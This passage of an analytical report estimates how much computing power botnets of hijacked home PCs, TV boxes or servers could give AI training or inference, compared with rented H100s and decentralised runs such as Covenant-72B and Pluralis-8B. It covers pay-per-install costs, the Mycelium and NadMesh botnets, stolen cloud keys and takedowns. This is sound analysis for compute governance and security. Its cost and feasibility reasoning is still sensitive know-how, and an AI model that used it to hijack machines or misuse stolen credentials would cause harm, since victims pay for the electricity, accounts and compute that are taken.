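In a follow-up message the same day, Gutmann added a second caveat, that a botnet would score far below a real supercomputer on LINPACK, the test used to rank supercomputers. LINPACK solves one very large system of equations, which requires processors to exchange data constantly. Gutmann doubted that the people running botnets would care about the score.

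Since then the record has risen almost 8,000-fold. China's LineShine took first place in the TOP500 ranking in June 2026 with 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s (TOP500, 2026). It kept the lead in November, when all 500 machines together reached 19.57 × 10^18, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*. Folding@home's publicized peak is still nominally slightly higher than LineShine's score, but it is only an eighth of the combined total for the list, which Folding@home once claimed to beat. The comparison also overstates home computers' performance, because LINPACK uses 64-bit numbers, which gaming cards process at a small fraction of their normal speed.

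Supercomputers are no longer the right comparison for AI computing power. The two largest AI data centres, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, together held about 2.1 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, according to Epoch AI figures in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*. Their combined peak in 16-bit arithmetic is roughly a thousand times LineShine's score, although that score measures a different kind of arithmetic.

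### What recent botnets consist of

Botnets have grown since Storm, but many of the largest now contain few PCs. 911 S5 is the main exception. The US Justice Department said in 2024 that its operator had infected millions of home Windows computers between 2014 and 2022, and that these computers were associated with more than 19 million internet addresses. Far fewer than 19 million computers must have been infected at any one time, since a household's address can change many times in eight years.

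BadBox 2.0 consists mostly of cheap Android television boxes, along with some tablets and projectors. In a July 2025 lawsuit, Google said it included more than 10 million devices. In December 2025, XLab, a Chinese security research group, counted about 1.8 million devices in Kimwolf, another network of television boxes. A few months earlier, XLab had put Aisuru, which is made up largely of home routers and cameras, at about 300,000 devices, while the internet company Cloudflare estimated 1 to 4 million. Such differences are normal, because one researcher may count addresses over a month and another the devices online in a day.

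The operators of these networks chose the devices for their internet connections, which they use to flood websites with traffic or to sell other people the use of a household's internet address. A camera serves either purpose about as well as a gaming PC, but it is nearly useless for arithmetic. If a router or camera manages 10^9 FLOP/s, a generous round figure for hardware without a usable graphics chip, then 300,000 of them have a combined peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, less than a third that of one H100.

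Television boxes do a little better because they have small graphics chips. Assuming 5 × 10^10 FLOP/s per box and the same allowances for time and efficiency as in the PC estimate below, 100,000 boxes would deliver less than one H100, and ten million would in theory match about 75. But a cheap box often has only one or two gigabytes of memory, most of it already in use, so even a small language model would barely fit.

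### An estimate for 100,000 infected PCs

The useful computing power of a botnet is the number of machines multiplied by four factors: the share with a usable graphics card, the speed of the card, the share of the day it is available, and utilisation. For 100,000 PCs, middling values give

100,000 × 0.25 × 10^13 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s

or about what 38 rented H100s deliver at 40 percent utilisation.

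The first factor, a quarter, is an assumption, though Folding@home gives an upper limit. Its March 2020 table shows 73 graphics cards for every 100 processors, but its volunteers included many hardware enthusiasts and some people with several cards. Laptops and plain desktops are far more common in offices and homes than among these volunteers. The low case below uses a tenth and the high case a half.

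The evidence on speed is better. The average card in Zimmerman and colleagues' conservative count ran at 1.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is the low case. One volunteer on the forum gave a peak of over 6 × 10^12 for an RTX 2070, and the RTX 3060, a mid-range card from 2021, reaches about 1.3 × 10^13. An average of 10^13 is therefore plausible for cards in use in 2026. Recent cards are several times faster in 16-bit arithmetic if the software can use their specialised circuits, so the high case is 3 × 10^13.

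Availability is the least certain input, because the 30 percent figure, a little over seven hours a day, is a guess at how long people leave a PC switched on without needing the graphics card themselves. The high case of 60 percent would require most owners never to turn the machine off. The 30 to 40 percent utilisation that data centres achieve in training is a natural upper limit for a botnet. Home machines should do worse because they have slow connections and mixed hardware.

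| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCs with a usable card | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Speed of each card (FLOP/s) | 1.7 × 10^12 | 10^13 | 3 × 10^13 |
| Time available | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Utilisation | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| **Delivered by 100,000 PCs (FLOP/s)** | 1.7 × 10^14 | 1.5 × 10^16 | 2.7 × 10^17 |
| Rented H100s that deliver the same | 0.4 | 38 | 675 |
| Total in 90 days (FLOP) | 1.3 × 10^21 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^24 |
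| Rent for the same at $2.95 an hour | $2,700 | $240,000 | $4.3 million |

The extremes are about 1,600 times apart, but each requires all four guesses to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a more likely range is about 4 to 170 H100s.

Including CPUs hardly changes the result. Folding@home's volunteers had about eight cores per machine. At the speed per core that Zimmerman and colleagues assumed, and with the same allowances for time and utilisation, the CPUs in 100,000 PCs would add the equivalent of one or two H100s.

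In the middle case, the botnet could do about twice the computing used to train INTELLECT-1 in 90 days, if its machines could work together on one model without losing efficiency. Completing a run of 10^24 FLOP in the same time would take about 860,000 infected PCs, and a run as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's would take 8.3 million. The frontier run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP would take about 2.6 billion, far more than any botnet could include.

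A network like 911 S5 could still have supplied substantial computing power. If a tenth of its 19 million addresses had belonged to separate PCs, all infected at the same time and as well equipped as the machines in the middle case, they would have matched about 710 H100s. In 90 days they would have performed 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly the training compute of South Korea's A.X K1. These assumptions are generous, since most of those PCs dated from years when graphics cards were slower. The operator's business was selling internet addresses, and the US charges concerned fraud committed through them.

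### Infected machines against rented chips

Criminals who want infected machines can pay others to supply them, usually at a price per thousand installations of their software. *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (Caballero, Grier and colleagues, 2011) found prices of $100 to $180 per thousand in the most sought-after countries, often the United States and Britain, and $7 to $8 in the cheapest, mostly in Asia. *Investigating Commercial Pay-per-Install* (Thomas and colleagues, 2016) found prices of $100 to $1,500 per thousand in a related business that distributes unwanted advertising software. Both studies are old, and neither market priced machines by their graphics cards, so these figures are only a rough guide to costs in 2026.

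At the 2011 prices for the most expensive countries, 100,000 infected PCs would cost $10,000 to $18,000. In the middle case, they would provide computing power over 90 days that would cost $240,000 to rent, or 2.7 cents per PC per day. A PC bought for 10 to 18 cents would therefore pay for itself within four to seven days, and one bought for $1.50 would take eight weeks. In the low case, even a ten-cent PC would take most of a year to pay for itself, and by then its owner may well have cleaned or replaced it.

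At middling values, a botnet thus looks much cheaper than renting, but the comparison is incomplete. Owners and antivirus programs remove infections, so the operator must keep buying replacements. If every machine lasted a month, the 90-day cost would triple, to between $30,000 and $54,000 at the 2011 prices and $450,000 at $1.50 each. Someone also has to write software that runs on thousands of different PCs. One engineer at the $300,000 a year assumed earlier would cost $75,000 for the three months, more than the machines at the 2011 prices. The group would also be committing a serious crime in every country where it had a victim.

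The rental price in the comparison is also too high because it is for a linked cluster of H100s, while the botnet consists of thousands of slow, separate cards that drop out without warning. The nearest lawful equivalent is a single machine rented from a marketplace for $1.49 an hour. At that price, the middle case's output is worth about $120,000. Even then, each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, while a typical gaming card has 8 or 12.

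Those drawbacks matter little for some work. A botnet can be cheaper than renting when the job breaks into many small pieces, each piece fits on one ordinary graphics card, and it doesn't matter if a result arrives late or not at all. Mining some cryptocurrencies meets these conditions, as does generating large amounts of text with a small open-weight model. A botnet is cheaper still for someone who already controls the machines for another purpose and pays nothing extra to use them for computing.

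Renting is better than using a botnet when the job needs a large model, quick answers or a firm finishing date. Kimi K3's parameters would fill the memory of about 200 eight-gigabyte cards, and passing each token between 200 homes would make the model very slow even if every computer stayed on. Renting is also better for small jobs such as light fine-tuning, where the chips cost too little for a botnet to be worth the trouble or risk.

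The botnet's victims pay for the electricity it uses. If a working graphics card draws 200 watts, the 25,000 cards in the middle case use 1,500 kilowatts on average, about 30 times as much as 38 H100s use before cooling. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost the owners about $324,000 over 90 days, more than the group would have paid to rent the H100s. Each household would pay only about $4 a month. An owner might notice a noisy fan or a slow game, but few would identify the cause from their electricity bill.

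## Covenant-72B and other models trained over the internet

The estimates for Folding@home and for botnets assumed that scattered machines could work on one model without waiting for each other. Several groups have built language models by decentralised training over the internet, and their results show how much computing time is lost to waiting. The largest of these runs, Covenant-72B, used about half of the 10^24 FLOP priced earlier. It ran on powerful servers whose owners had signed up, and very little of the method would carry over to hijacked home computers.

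*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects of this kind from the largest AI companies' practice of spreading one training run over several of their own sites. The companies do this because it is hard to find several gigawatts of electricity in one place, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Unlike small groups, they can also lay their own fibre between sites.

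### Why slow links matter

In data parallelism, the usual method, every site holds a complete copy of the model and takes a share of each batch of training text. Each site calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how each parameter should change to fit its share of the text better. The sites then average their gradients and make the same change to every copy. No site can start the next batch until the average arrives, so the slowest connection limits the speed of the whole run.

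Epoch AI calculates what this would mean for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, if each site had a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, so the number of updates is

(14.8 × 10^12) ÷ (63 × 10^6) ≈ 235,000

For each update, a site sends a 32-bit number for every parameter and receives one back:

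2 × (671 × 10^9) × 32 ÷ (60 × 10^6) ≈ 716,000 seconds, or 8.3 days

At that rate, 235,000 updates take about 5,300 years, all of it spent on communication. Epoch AI rounds this to 5,000. The fastest data-centre networks carry 3.2 terabits a second, according to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024), and at that speed one exchange takes 13 seconds. On the home connection, sites could synchronise a model of at most about 600 million parameters within ten minutes.

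### Ways to send less

The most important remedy is to exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google researchers published in 2023, all the sites start from the same parameters, θ. Each site then trains alone for H steps on its own data and ends up with slightly different parameters, θ_1 at the first site, θ_2 at the second and so on. Each subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, and the M sites average the differences:

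Δ = [(θ − θ_1) + (θ − θ_2) + … + (θ − θ_M)] ÷ M

They treat Δ like an ordinary gradient and use it to update the shared model, carrying over some momentum from earlier rounds. Every site then starts the next round from the updated model. Epoch AI reports that H can be as high as 500 with only a small loss of quality. With 500 steps between exchanges, the 5,300 years fall to just under 11.

Google has since refined the method. Plain DiLoCo reduces total traffic but still sends each update in one burst. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in fragments at different times while training continues. Both versions make every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, removes that requirement. A central server merges the fragments once a minimum number of sites have sent theirs, and late sites catch up afterwards.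 In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, one tightly linked group spent 40 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 86 percent for 16 independent groups.

Sites can also compress what they send. SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, cuts each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Each number takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, which makes the update smaller by a factor of

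(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

The site records what it left out and adds most of it to the next update, so it eventually sends changes that are small but persistent.

Together, 500 local steps and 146-fold compression would reduce the 5,300 years to about 27 days. This figure is theoretical, because nobody has shown that a model of this size would train well with both savings at these levels. Covenant-72B used 30 local steps, and at that setting the exchanges would take nearly 15 months.

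These methods still require each site to hold the whole model. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) identify this as the remaining obstacle in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* and propose a way around it for mixture-of-experts models. Pluralis, a company that organises public training runs, divides the model by layers instead. One machine holds the first few layers and passes its results to a machine that holds the next few, so each needs only enough memory for its own part.

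The machines must then communicate for every passage of text. In Pluralis' 2026 model, a passage has 4,096 tokens and the layers describe each token with 5,120 numbers. One transfer is therefore 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds at 200 megabits a second. Pluralis restricted the layers so that their results always lie in a much smaller mathematical space, and the machines send only the coordinates within it. Each transfer is 100 times smaller, and the receiving machine can still reconstruct the original results exactly.

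### INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B

In 2024, the training of INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, showed that DiLoCo worked at a useful scale. Thirty sponsors supplied up to 14 servers at a time, each with eight H100s, in five countries. The servers trained independently for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, then spent one to seven minutes exchanging updates in 8-bit form. This schedule and format reduced traffic 400-fold. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the servers spent 83 percent of their time computing when spread across continents and 96 percent when all were in the United States.

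The servers' links ran at 500 megabits to 4 gigabits a second, far above home internet speeds, but connections still slowed at random. The team paused the whole run for the 30 to 60 minutes that a new server needed to download the current model. These pauses were tolerable because a new server joined only every few days.

Covenant-72B followed in March 2026. It has 72 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens:

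6 × (72 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

Training Covenant-72B took eight times the compute used for INTELLECT-1 and a twentieth of that used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes up to 20 sites contributing at once, each with at least eight B200s. Anyone with such a server could join, and at least 70 participants did during the run. A program called Gauntlet tested a sample of their updates by measuring whether each one improved the model, and participants earned rewards through the cryptocurrency network Bittensor.

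Each round had 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication, so the sites spent 94.5 percent of their time computing. With an average of 16.9 sites, a round covered about 200 million tokens. The run therefore needed about 5,500 rounds, or around 80 days.

Lidin and colleagues report link speeds of at most 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads, which are hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it at 110 megabits a second takes almost two and a half minutes, and downloading 16 others at 500 megabits a second takes over eight minutes more. At those speeds, the sites would have spent a third of their time waiting. If the figures were instead in megabytes a second, the speeds would be eight times higher and would fit much better, but the run would have depended on connections few households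 have.

The finished model is respectable but dated. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model of similar size trained on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6 percent but did better on some tests of common sense. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024.

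Using more distributed compute does not guarantee a better model. Lidin and colleagues also tested Consilience, a decentralised model with 40 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, which works out at 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP. It scored below INTELLECT-1 on all seven of their tests, despite using nearly five times as much compute. Its 24.2 percent on MMLU is no better than guessing among four answers.

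### Pluralis and gaming cards

Pluralis has come closest to using hardware that ordinary people own. In 2025 it trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters on more than 1,700 consumer-grade chips. The run covered only 36.6 billion tokens, according to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, so it took about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP. The same work would cost about $3,500 on rented H100s.

A much larger run, Pluralis-8B, lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026. It trained 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and used 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP, half as much as INTELLECT-1. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports 330 outside machines over the 40 days, with about 60 connected at any one time. More than half had a top gaming card, the RTX 4090 or 5090, and the rest had workstation or server cards. Altogether, the machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. When many left at once around step 40,000,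 the model's error rose briefly, then fell again without anyone stepping in.

The chips in the run, including Pluralis's own, had a combined peak of about 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 40 H100-equivalents. Pluralis kept the first and last stages of the model on its own machines, and those machines supplied 30 percent of that total. It also ran four machines in each of the five middle stages. If those were as fast as the outside machines in the same stages, Pluralis supplied a little under half of the run's computing power.

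For each unit of peak speed, the run processed 63 percent as many tokens as a conventional H100 cluster. The middle stages, where the outside machines worked, ran at 19 to 22 percent of their chips' peak speed. The middle case of the earlier botnet estimate assumed 20 percent, which looks reasonable for well-connected machines but is probably too high for infected home PCs.

| Run | Finished | FLOP | Hardware | Cost of the same FLOP on rented H100s |
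|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s | $126,000 |
| Pluralis' 7.5-billion-parameter model | 2025 | 1.6 × 10^21 | Over 1,700 consumer-grade chips | $3,500 |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 sites, each with at least 8 B200s | $1 million |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 3.1 × 10^22 | About 100 machines at a time | $65,000 |

The last column uses $2.95 an hour and 40 percent utilisation, as before. A group with the money for any of these runs could have rented a single cluster and avoided the engineering needed to train over the internet. The organisers spread the work chiefly to let people without a data centre take part.

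### What more sites cost

Copies of a model that train separately drift apart, and averaging them does not fully correct for this. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, trained with DiLoCo using one, two, four and eight copies. With eight copies, the smallest model's prediction error was 3.9 percent higher than under ordinary training, and the largest model's was 1.1 percent higher. Even the smaller difference matters, because reducing the error by 1 percent takes a lot of extra compute.

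Epoch AI converts the difference between one site and eight into a 1.5-fold loss of training compute. It then assumes that every further eightfold increase in sites raises the compute needed by another factor of 1.5. By that rule, 20 sites need 1.8 times as much compute as one site to get the same result. The earlier sixfold figure for 10,000 sites comes from the same rule.

The rule is weak evidence beyond eight sites, the most that Charles and colleagues tested. It may overstate the penalty for large models, because the penalty shrank steadily as the models grew. Covenant-72B's scores also suggest a smaller penalty at 20 sites than the rule implies, although newer training data may have raised those scores. For a botnet, the rule probably understates the penalty, because the copies in the experiments ran on identical hardware that never switched off.

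### Growth and the distance to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest decentralised training projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the compute used in frontier training was growing fivefold a year. The largest decentralised runs still used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. At those rates, decentralised projects would catch up in about five and a half years.

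Growth since then appears to have been much slower. Covenant-72B, which was already in training when Epoch AI wrote, used only 1.6 times as much compute as Consilience. Another twentyfold increase would have produced a run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2026, but Pluralis' 2026 runs were far smaller than Covenant-72B. The latest, a September test of a 13-billion-parameter model, used about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. Unless another group has finished a larger run, the record is now about 6,000 times smaller than a frontier run at the end of 2025, which used 3 × 10^27 FLOP, and the gap has probably widened.

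Epoch AI already doubted that decentralised projects would gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade. It estimates that they could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, based on comparisons with Folding@home at its peak and with the Bitcoin network, whose equipment is worth about $30 billion, roughly the price of a gigawatt AI data centre. The lower figure uses Folding@home's headline speed, so the corrections made earlier would reduce it to less than tenfold. The upper figure assumes that projects pay people to buy hardware, as Bitcoin does, and a group that wanted to train a model secretly could hardly recruit on that scale.

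Even the slower growth matters for rules that rely on finding large data centres, because Covenant-72B had no single site for an inspector to visit.

### If the machines were hijacked

Most home computers lack the memory for any of this. During training, each parameter typically takes up 16 bytes: 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages that guide the updates. For 72 billion parameters, that makes

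(72 × 10^9) × 16 ≈ 1.15 × 10^12 bytes, or 1,150 gigabytes

A server with eight B200s has somewhat more memory than this, which explains the minimum for joining Covenant-72B. Holding one copy of the model would take 96 gaming cards with 12 gigabytes each, with no room left for the text being processed.

A botnet that put a whole model on each graphics card could train models of up to about 750 million parameters. Under a common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, training a model of that size takes about 7 × 10^19 FLOP. One rented H100 could train it in two days for around $140.

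Splitting a model's layers across machines, as Pluralis does, gets around the memory limit in principle. But Pluralis still required each machine to have at least 24 gigabytes of graphics card memory, 80 gigabytes of main memory and a download speed of 200 megabits a second. The median outside machine had 504 gigabytes of main memory, while a gaming PC usually has 16 or 32. So many of these machines were probably servers fitted with gaming cards, and Pluralis says its runs include machines from cloud providers and GPU marketplaces. Pluralis-8B is therefore weak evidence that home computers could train such a model.

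Owners also switch their computers off. The botnet estimate was based on each PC being available for about seven hours a day. In a chain of 100 PCs that each stay on for seven hours, one drops out about every four minutes. Spare machines at each stage can keep the chain going, but a replacement cannot contribute immediately. In Pluralis-8B, a newcomer spent 500 steps catching up before its work counted. At about 50 seconds a step, this took almost seven hours, so a typical infected PC would have switched off just as it became useful. Judging from the number that joined, Pluralis' outside machines stayed for about three days at a time on average. A different design might shorten the wait, but newcomers would then bring more out-of-date parameters into the model.

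The traffic would be hard for a household to miss. Pluralis-8B processed about 170,000 tokens, or 42 passages of text, a second, and each middle stage split them among roughly 16 machines. Each machine had to send results forward and gradients back for two or three passages a second. This meant uploading continuously at about 35 megabits a second, or 380 gigabytes a day, which is more than half of a typical home connection's capacity. Video call quality would drop, and the internet provider would have a record of the traffic.

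Covenant-72B's method needs less uploading, but every site downloads every other site's update, so the amount each one receives grows with the size of the network. In a network of 20 sites, each receives less than 40 gigabytes a round. With 1,000 sites, each would receive 2 terabytes, which no home connection could carry in 20 minutes. A central server could average the updates first, but thousands of infected machines would then depend on one server that investigators could find and shut down.

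Even without these losses, the middle-case botnet of 100,000 PCs, which delivers 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, would still need a year to match the total compute used to train Covenant-72B.

In all of these runs, the computers' owners had chosen to take part and wanted the work to finish. They supplied suitable hardware and kept it running. The organisers spent much of their effort screening out faulty or dishonest participants. A botnet operator would have less reason to fear dishonest participants, but would have to deal with owners and antivirus programs removing its software.

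These objections apply to home computers, but hijacked servers in data centres would have the memory, connections and steady power that decentralised training needs. A thief with access to servers at several providers could in principle link them. The training could then run only until the providers or their customers noticed the stolen use, which would cost about $76 an hour at rental prices for every eight B200s.

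### Work that suits scattered machines

Scattered machines do better at reinforcement learning, because much of the work is generating answers for a program to score. This is inference, so the machines doing it have no gradients to exchange. They download the model, work separately and send back text. Their copy of the model can be two to five updates old, according to Epoch AI, so training can continue while they download a new one.

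*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the first large test of this, in which Prime Intellect further trained a 32-billion-parameter model with the help of volunteers around the world. Epoch AI counted more than 800 participating machines. The machines that wrote answers used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* reports that writing answers often takes more than 90 percent of the time in such runs. Pluralis used ordinary Apple computers to write the answers and a data-centre chip to update the model.

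A botnet could therefore contribute to reinforcement learning, but its operator would still need proper AI chips to update the model. Memory would again limit the choice of model. A model of INTELLECT-2's size takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits and 16 gigabytes when compressed to 4 bits, still too much for an 8- or 12-gigabyte graphics card. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits and fits easily. The operator would also have to send a new copy to every machine after each update, and 64 gigabytes takes 43 minutes to download at 200 megabits a second.

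The most suitable jobs, such as the bulk writing with a small open-weight model discussed earlier, need no updates. Thousands of separate PCs could run such a model equally well to sort documents or produce training examples for another model.

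## The Mycelium advertisement: a botnet offered as an AI service

A seller on a criminal forum has offered botnet computing of this kind as a commercial service. The security firm Flare, which monitors such forums, reported in July 2026 on an advertisement for software called the Mycelium Framework. Morag (2026), in *Mycelium Framework*, calls it the first offer Flare has seen that presents a botnet as an AI service. Botnet operators have long rented out their networks for other purposes. Parts of Aisuru, for example, rented for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, according to Hackread's *Cloudflare Blocks Aisuru Botnet Powered Largest Ever 29.7 Tbps DDoS Attack*, but customers were buying a flood of internet traffic rather than computing power.

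### What the seller offered

The seller describes a program for Windows and Linux that records each infected computer's processor and graphics card, any AI model installed on it, and any keys for paid AI services. Such a key is a string of characters that lets a program use the service, and anyone with a copy can run up charges on the owner's account. A central controller then gives each machine work that suits it. The seller calls the AI part the "Mind Collective".

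Morag sketches how the work might be split into three tiers. Machines with a stolen key for a leading closed model would do the most valuable writing, such as messages aimed at company executives. Machines with their own small model would handle bulk jobs like spam, sorting and summarising. Machines with only an ordinary processor would prepare data and pass tasks along. The controller would also assign password cracking, rerun failed jobs and collect the results, much as software does on a lawful computing cluster.

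In the top tier, the infected computer does almost no computing. It forwards a request to an AI company, which runs the model in its data centre and bills the victim's account. The most capable part of the service would therefore need stolen accounts but no hijacked graphics cards.

### How strong the evidence is

The only evidence for Mycelium is a forum post of about 1,700 words. The seller supplied no code and no proof that the software had ever run. Flare searched its own records and other underground sources and found only unrelated, lawful projects with the same name. Morag reports no price, no customer and no number of infected machines, so there is no basis for estimating how much computing power the service has, if any.

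Morag still finds the offer credible because nearly everything on the seller's list has already been done separately by earlier malware. That is good evidence that somebody could build such a botnet, but weak evidence that this seller has, since anyone familiar with the earlier malware could list its features in an advertisement. Morag also suspects that the seller used AI to polish the text, and treats the post's technical language as a sign of a real product in one place and as marketing fluff elsewhere. Flare sells the monitoring that finds such posts, so it benefits if they seem important.

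There is probably some demand for the cheaper tiers. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a survey of the underground market by the security firm Rapid7, found that criminals mostly use AI to speed up routine work such as drafting fraudulent emails, and that they have adopted fully autonomous hacking systems less than expected. One advertisement is not enough to tell whether Mycelium is a working product, an unfinished project or an attempt to cheat buyers.

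### Why inference and not training

The offer, as Morag reports it, includes nothing about training large models. Password cracking and inference both split into independent jobs. Websites normally store passwords in scrambled form, and a cracking program scrambles one guess after another until it finds a match. A controller can give each machine a different range of guesses, so the machines never need to communicate with each other. If one switches off, another can repeat its range.

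Inference is similar, provided that the whole model fits on one machine. To write a token, a graphics card has to read the entire model from its memory. An RTX 3060 reads about 360 gigabytes a second, so with a 7-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 gigabytes it can write at most

360 ÷ 4 = 90 tokens a second

for a single user. At roughly four characters a token, that is 360 bytes, or 2.9 kilobits, of text a second. Each outside machine in the middle stages of Pluralis-8B had to upload about 35 megabits a second, some 12,000 times as much. Losing a machine also matters much less than in training, because the controller loses only one unfinished answer and asks for it again.

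An internet provider would be unlikely to notice so little traffic. The owner is more likely to notice, because the graphics card is busy when it should be idle. Morag advises companies to record their machines' normal processor, memory and graphics-card use and investigate departures from it.

### NadMesh and the value of a stolen key

In the same month, security researchers at QiAnXin XLab found NadMesh, a working botnet aimed at AI systems. The evidence in their *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* (2026) is much stronger than Flare's because they had samples of the malware and analysed the code of its controller. NadMesh appeared in early July and was still at an early stage when they wrote.

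The botnet's operator gives priority to internet-exposed servers that run AI tools such as Ollama, a program for running language models, or ComfyUI, which generates images. QiAnXin XLab concludes that the operator cares less about the machines than about what is stored on them, including cloud credentials, tokens that control whole clusters of servers, and access to AI models. The infected machines search for further victims and send back what they find. Someone looking for computing power would also target these servers first, because they often have good graphics cards, but XLab describes no component that mines cryptocurrency or runs models on the victims' chips.

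The operator claimed, on its control panel, to have 3,811 different AWS keys by mid-July, according to The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026). Of the last 100 records, 47 were sets of stolen credentials and 41 were lists of AI models. Some of the listed models were labelled "cloud", which suggests that the server was passing requests to a model hosted elsewhere. In that case, the thief gains use of somebody's account rather than a local chip. The 3,811 figure needs some caution because it comes from a criminal and counts key identifiers, whether or not the keys still work.

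Even so, one good key can be more useful to a thief than a large botnet. If it opens an account with permission to run a single server with eight H100s, the thief would have as much computing power as about 21,000 infected PCs, in the middle case of the earlier estimate, for as long as the access lasted. The victim would pay Amazon about $1,150 a day. If one in a hundred of the 3,811 keys opened such an account, together they would give access to about 300 H100s, close to the 325 that could perform 10^24 FLOP in 90 days.

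One in a hundred is only an illustration, and the true share may be far lower. Many accounts have no quota for the best chips, and careful owners limit each key to what its program needs. The thief would also have to go unnoticed for three months while the bills mounted. But a stolen key needs no upkeep, and it may give access to a closed model that no home computer could run, which the thief can also resell.

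Some attackers take over AI servers for their internet connections rather than for credentials or computing power. Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, found criminals hijacking servers that ran Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and using them for ordinary traffic floods. This case and NadMesh suggest that credentials and internet connections are usually easier to turn into money than stolen computing power, with cryptocurrency mining as the main exception.

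### What happens to the machines after a takedown

In a typical takedown, police and technology companies seize the servers and internet domains the operator uses to control the botnet. The infected devices remain in people's homes, usually with the same security flaws, so another criminal can take them over.

That happened after US authorities charged an Oregon man in August 2025 with running Rapper Bot, a botnet for hire. Since April, Rapper Bot had carried out over 370,000 attacks on 18,000 victims, according to the US Department of Justice. Jacobs reports in *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks* that rival operators soon used up to 95,000 of the freed machines in new campaigns. Aisuru took more than a quarter of them and later launched some of the largest attacks on record. XLab's *Botnets never die* (APNIC, 2025) reports that Aisuru had earlier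 gone quiet, in September 2024, after researchers exposed it, but that a new version appeared the following month.

On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Aisuru and three other botnets, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) puts the total at more than three million infected devices, mostly video recorders, cameras and routers. By the earlier estimates, the devices together would have delivered less computing power than 20 rented H100s, even if two million of them had been television boxes.

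The day before the operation, researchers at the network company Nokia described a successor botnet that was infecting tens of thousands of television boxes and deleting rival malware from them, according to FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026).

Counts of very large attacks, above one terabit a second, do not show a clear effect either. Cloudflare blocked 219 of them in the last quarter of 2025 and 130 in the first quarter of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare says 1 Tbps DDoS attacks grew sixfold in the second quarter* (2026). In the second quarter, just after the takedown, there were 805. The number then fell to 251 in the third quarter, which Cloudflare (2026) thinks may reflect the March operation. The delay makes that explanation doubtful, although Krebs on Security reported that Canadian police also arrested KimWolf's alleged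 operator in May. The counts are also an imperfect measure of botnets. In its report on the first half of the year, Cloudflare (2026) found that attackers were relying less on floods sent directly from botnets and more on bouncing traffic off other people's servers, which multiplies its volume.

The takedown of Sality on 31 August 2026 may last longer. Sality, which infected Windows PCs, first appeared in 2003 and had up to a million machines at its peak, according to Europol figures in The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026). By 2026 it had just over 15,000. The machines passed orders to one another, so there was no central server to seize. The security firm CrowdStrike instead cut the operator off by replacing the addresses in each machine's contact list with those of its own servers, according to its *Peer Pressure* (2026). Malware that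 Sality had already installed keeps running until someone removes it. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit security group, is working with internet providers to find and notify the owners, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

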